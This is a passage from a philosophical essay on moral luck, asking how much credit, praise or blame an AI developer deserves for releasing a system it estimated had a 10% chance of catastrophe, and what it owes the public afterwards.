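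Kneer and Skoczeń argue that side-by-side comparisons can be trusted because, if results were part of what people mean by blame, they should still affect blame when people can see that nothing else differs. The effect of results persists for punishment, but for blame it shrinks and comes from about a quarter of the people in their two side-by-side experiments.

However, someone who reads two stories that differ only in their endings can easily guess that the experimenter is interested in consistency. Some participants may have given matching answers to avoid looking irrational, while still feeling that Anna was worse. Their considered answers might be right, but they would be weaker evidence that the feeling was just a mistake about probability.

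One could also defend the people who saw a single case, since an accident is some evidence that the risk was high. Kneer and Machery reply that even if this is reasonable, negligence depends on how likely the harm was when the person acted, not on how likely it looks now. The defence also doesn't help us compare A with B, because we already know what risk each of them took.

A more basic limit is that a majority can be wrong about morality. Moore and Hartman, who think results affect blame, would not have to give up their view if 87% of people disagreed with it. But the experiments do weaken arguments that start from our reactions to harm, as Moore's does, because some of those reactions seem to depend on overestimating the risk. Levy (2019) observes in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck* that even one person's intuitions are never entirely consistent, so any philosophical account has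 to reject some of them. It is reasonable to reject intuitions that mostly disappear when people compare the two cases.

Even if A and B are equally to blame, we can't tell from the experiments how much blame they deserve. People could make their judgments consistent by being harsher on A or gentler on B. To choose, they would have to decide how bad it was to accept a 10% chance of catastrophe. These studies don't settle that question, because their participants were judging a mother who answered the phone.

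## Does the lucky developer deserve praise, and what does it owe afterwards?

In most of the experiments, participants judged how much blame a lucky or unlucky person deserves. But if Developer A's system works well for years, the public is more likely to ask how much praise A deserves. People might praise A for the good result, the skill that produced it, or the motive behind it.

Someone can be glad about the result without having to praise A. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly distinguishes how desirable an act is from how well it reflects on the person who does it. Two people who give the same amount to Oxfam do equal good, but they don't deserve equal praise if one gives out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommends it.

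### Success and skill

Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, grades an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. If a gust of wind blows a skilful archer's well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, the arrow hits the target because of the wind rather than her skill.

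How much credit A deserves for its safe system similarly depends on why the system is safe. Imagine three versions of A, all of which deploy after estimating a 10% chance of catastrophe:

- Skilled A's safety work made its system aligned. Without that work, the system would have been dangerous.
- Sincere A worked just as hard on safety, but its system would have been aligned anyway.
- Idle A ran the tests but did nothing to make its system safe. The system was aligned by default.

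Skilled A can take credit for its success because the success is apt, meaning that it comes from A's skill. Idle A's success is more a matter of luck, like an ace served by a poor tennis player who swings wildly.

Sincere A is harder to judge, because the credit it deserves depends on whether its work would have succeeded if the system had needed it. A lifeguard who watches a calm sea all day saves nobody, but the swimmers have reason to thank her for being there. Sincere A deserves similar thanks if its methods would have corrected a dangerous system, but only credit for trying if they would have failed.

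A fragile success can still be creditable, so Skilled A can deserve credit even if it was lucky to avoid a failure to which it gave a 10% chance. In *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of Sosa's 2021 book of the same name, Greco discusses a baseball fielder who makes a superb catch under lights that could easily have gone out. She gets full credit for the catch. Sosa thinks she may take the lights for granted because nothing suggests that they are about to fail. Skilled A did have a warning in its own estimate of the risk. That doesn't make its safety work any less skilful, but it does count against the decision to rely on that work.

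A real developer would also struggle to find out which version of A it was. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 40% without any safety work, and the work reduced it to 10% without ever making a safe system dangerous. Out of 100 such systems, 60 would have been safe anyway, 30 would be safe because of the work, and 10 would still be dangerous. The work therefore made the difference in only 30 of the 90 safe systems. A developer that knew only that its system was safe should be about one-third confident that its work made the difference, even though such work prevents three-quarters of the expected catastrophes.

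### Praise for the work and blame for the release

Sosa's example of a hunter fits Skilled A better than the archer does, because a hunter can choose his shots, while an archer in a competition has to shoot when her turn comes. Suppose the hunter has been drinking and shoots in stormy weather. He happens to be just sober enough to shoot well, and the wind drops at the right moment. The shot is apt, because his skill explains why it hit, but he took too great a risk in attempting it.

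Skilled A likewise deserves credit for making the system safe and blame for releasing it when it did. We can consistently hold both judgments, just as we can admire a brilliant operation and still want the surgeon disciplined because the patient never agreed to it.

One objection is that the safety work can't be neatly separated from the release, because the work helped make the release look acceptable. That is a fair criticism of people who did the work to get the launch approved, but it is much less fair to researchers who wanted the system to be safe and argued for waiting.

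Greco explains that Sosa calls a shot "fully apt" only if the archer also shows competence in choosing to take it. Developer C could achieve this, since it both worked to make its system safe and chose a reasonable time to release it. Sosa also says a hunter can hold back well or badly. The aim of holding back is to avoid failure, but a hunter who passes up a shot he obviously should have taken has made a mistake, even though he hasn't missed. A developer makes the same mistake if it keeps delaying a system when the remaining danger is tiny and patients urgently need what the system could discover.

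None of this is yet moral praise. As Sosa points out, a murderer's shot can be an excellent shot.

### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but hardly anyone would praise him morally for it. According to Arpaly, this is because people deserve moral praise for a right act only if they do it for the reasons that make it right.

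A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only for profit doesn't deserve praise for it, even if the profit motive reliably leads to fair prices. Arpaly compares the shopkeeper to someone who reads *Lolita* because it is scandalous. The reader has picked a great novel, but for a reason unrelated to its greatness. A developer that makes its systems safe only because unsafe ones lose customers is in the same position. The public should be glad if the market works that way, but it doesn't owe the developer any admiration.

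Philosophers disagree about what the right reasons are. Singh describes two main views in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*. Arpaly and Julia Markovits think people must act on whatever makes the act right, such as the fact that it will save a life. Paulina Sliwa and Zoe Johnson King think people must be moved by the thought that the act is right. Singh argues that someone could meet either condition and still do the right thing by accident.

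In one of Singh's examples, Anna tells her friend a painful truth. She cares deeply about honesty and not at all about her friend's feelings. Telling the truth turns out to be right, all things considered, and Anna does it because it is the truth. But she never weighed honesty against her friend's pain, so Singh thinks she deserves no credit for getting it right. He concludes that, to deserve credit, people must act on moral reasons because they take those reasons to be strong enough to make the act right.

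This matters if rightness depends on the facts, in which case A's release was right because the system was safe and useful. If A's executives thought only about the cures it might discover and ignored the danger, they were like Anna. If they did weigh the danger, they still didn't know that the system was aligned, which is what made the release right. Either way, they did the right thing by accident. If rightness depends on the evidence instead, the release was wrong, so there is no right act to praise.

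The safety researchers can have a better claim to praise. Singh reports Johnson King's argument that an act can have moral worth even when success was highly uncertain, as long as the person tried to act rightly and succeeded. Skilled A's researchers can therefore deserve moral credit for protecting people, even though they couldn't be sure their methods would work.

Sincere A's researchers are more like Singh's Dora, who goes to a concert because she wrongly believes the proceeds will go to charity. She has forgotten that she promised a friend she would be there, so she keeps her promise by accident. Dora deserves credit for her generosity, but not for keeping the promise. Sincere A's researchers similarly deserve credit for their effort and concern, but not for the system's safety.

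| | Credit for the system being safe | Praise for the safety work | Blame for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled A | Yes | Yes, if it was done to protect people | Yes |
| Sincere A | No | Yes, for the effort and the concern | Yes |
| Idle A | No | None to praise | Yes |

The developers may differ in a way the last column doesn't show. Arpaly thinks people are blameworthy when they respond too little to moral reasons, even if they mean no harm. Her example is Mary, who knows she should return a friend's book but doesn't go to the post office because it is freezing outside. Mary cares about keeping her promises, but not very much. The executives of Skilled A and Sincere A cared enough about other people's safety to pay for research, but not enough to wait. Idle A's executives seem to have cared even less, which makes them more blameworthy. But Skilled A had shown that it knew how to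 make its system safer, so it had less excuse for stopping when the estimated risk was still 10%.

Outsiders will often be unsure about a developer's motives. Arpaly discusses Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor after her first affair ends but loses interest in good works when her next lover appears. Madame Bovary seems to be in love with the idea of being good. A company can be similarly attached to its image as the careful developer, and the best evidence of its motives is probably what happens to its safety work when a rival gets ahead.

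### Can a good result add to praise?

If a catastrophe can't make B more blameworthy than A, it would be odd if a good result could make A more praiseworthy. Hartman also treats praise and blame alike, but he thinks luck in results can affect both. Hales describes this as the central thesis of Hartman's book *In Defense of Moral Luck* in a review of the same title.

Hartman argues mainly from cases of wrongdoing, but his example of three assassins can be adapted to praise. Suppose three people see a child drowning. The first would throw a rope, but a locked gate keeps her from reaching one. The second throws a rope, but the wind carries it away. The third throws a rope and saves the child. If the second deserves more praise than the first, although they differ only because of the gate, Hartman could say that the third may deserve more than the second.

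Kant would disagree. He wrote that if a good will achieved nothing despite its greatest efforts, "like a jewel, it would still shine by itself". Michael Zimmerman reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing how much people are responsible for from how responsible they are. The third rescuer can take credit for a life, but is no more praiseworthy than the second, who tried just as hard to save the child. The child's parents would find this hard to accept.

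Luck also affects who gets the chance to earn praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Philip Swenson's case of Alice, who finds a drowning child on her walk, and Claire, who meets nobody. Alice has a 90% chance of rescuing the child. She earns 10 units of praise if she does and 90 units of blame if she doesn't, so her expected score is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 90) = 0, the same as Claire's. On this view, a firm that never gets to build a powerful system misses the chance to earn praise but also avoids the risk of blame.

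Praising A for its luck hurts C. This weakens one defence of treating praise and blame differently, which is that undeserved blame hurts someone while undeserved praise is merely generous. Even if results can add to praise, they presumably magnify something that was already praiseworthy. That would help C, and perhaps Skilled A's researchers, but it wouldn't make a reckless release admirable.

### When luck might be enough

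Holden Karnofsky suggested early on, in 2023, that the world might get through the development of powerful AI largely by luck. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than about 10%, even if the groups working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He called such an outcome "success without dignity".

Karnofsky thought alignment might be extremely hard, but that it might also be easy for systems about as capable as people. If it is easy, simple measures, such as using some AI systems to look for dangers in others, might help a lot. He observed that most successful human ventures look messy up close, and that someone sleeping under a bednet full of holes won't necessarily get malaria.

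This forecast leaves open who would deserve credit if it came true. A world that succeeded without dignity could contain Skilled A, Sincere A and Idle A. Karnofsky also said he didn't want anyone to relax, because extra work could improve the odds even if it later proved unnecessary.

A forecast can affect blame if it gives a developer good reason to think the risk is low. But A's 10% estimate already allowed for the possibility that alignment is easy, so A can't count that possibility again in its defence.

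### What A owes the people it endangered

Wolf (2013), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, says we can't control whether "the arrows of our actions hit their targets." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks there is an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for what one's actions bring about, even when one isn't to blame. It resembles generosity because it involves giving more than justice requires.

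Michael Moore replies that if people who cause more harm should blame themselves more, no good reason remains to deny moral luck. Darren Domsky objects that besides wanting such people to blame themselves, we judge them to be more blameworthy. Wolf's defenders can answer that accepting a burden is different from deserving blame for it.

Wolf's virtue fits D best, since D caused a catastrophe without being at fault. A is nearly the opposite case, because it was at fault but caused no harm. Still, a developer that takes credit for the safe system should be equally willing to take responsibility for the danger it created.

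In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people must answer for harm, even when they are not at fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it. A lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child owes the family an acknowledgement of his part, an explanation of what happened and some assurance that he took care.

A caused no harm, so it doesn't meet this condition. But Kiener presents the condition as sufficient, not necessary. A still has to answer on more ordinary grounds. Most philosophers who write about answerability think people must answer for conduct that reflects their judgment. A's release reflected its judgment that a 10% risk to everyone else was acceptable, so people can reasonably ask why it thought so.

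Kiener also draws on John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on doesn't disappear. If you should have taken your children to the beach today and didn't, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. A had a reason not to endanger people but can no longer act on it. The next best thing is probably to tell them what it did and make sure not to do it again.

Telling them would mean publishing the 10% estimate, naming who approved the release and explaining why they didn't wait. A should also try to find out why its system was safe and share the answer, since other developers may be about to rely on the same methods. But these disclosures could help a prosecutor, and technical details could help attackers, although A could give those details to a regulator in confidence.

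For A, changing its practice matters more than apologizing. If A releases its next system on another 10% estimate, it will show that it has learned nothing. A might also give up some of the money it made by releasing early, for example by paying for independent testing. Nobody could claim a particular sum, but A earned that money partly by exposing other people to danger.

### Regret when nothing went wrong

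It is less clear what A's executives should feel. Agent-regret, which Bernard Williams's lorry driver feels, involves thinking that it would have been much better to have acted otherwise. In A's case this seems false, because waiting would have delayed the benefits and saved nobody.

Whether A should regret its release depends on what regret is about. If regret is discomfort at how things turned out compared with how they might have been, A has nothing to regret. If people should regret decisions that their reasons at the time didn't justify, A should regret its release and D should not regret its own.

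Guilt is probably a better word for what A's executives should feel, since agent-regret is most useful for describing people who did nothing wrong.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that the people who design, develop and deploy non-lethal autonomous weapons should accept moral responsibility beforehand for the weapons' unpredictable actions. They call this a "moral gambit", meant to ensure that someone is responsible even for harm nobody could have foreseen.

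One objection is that institutions rarely hold their own members to account. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon later announced that it would punish nobody. If accepting responsibility has no consequences, it gives people little reason to be careful. The opposite worry is that real accountability would make officials too cautious, as critics say of drug regulators.

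The proposal has further problems in A's case. Accepting responsibility isn't the same as getting permission from the people one endangers. The promise would also require nothing of A if the system was safe, and might be impossible to keep if the system killed everyone. A more useful promise would be to publish the risk estimate and the reasons for the release one year afterwards, however things turned out, because A would have to keep that promise even if it was lucky.
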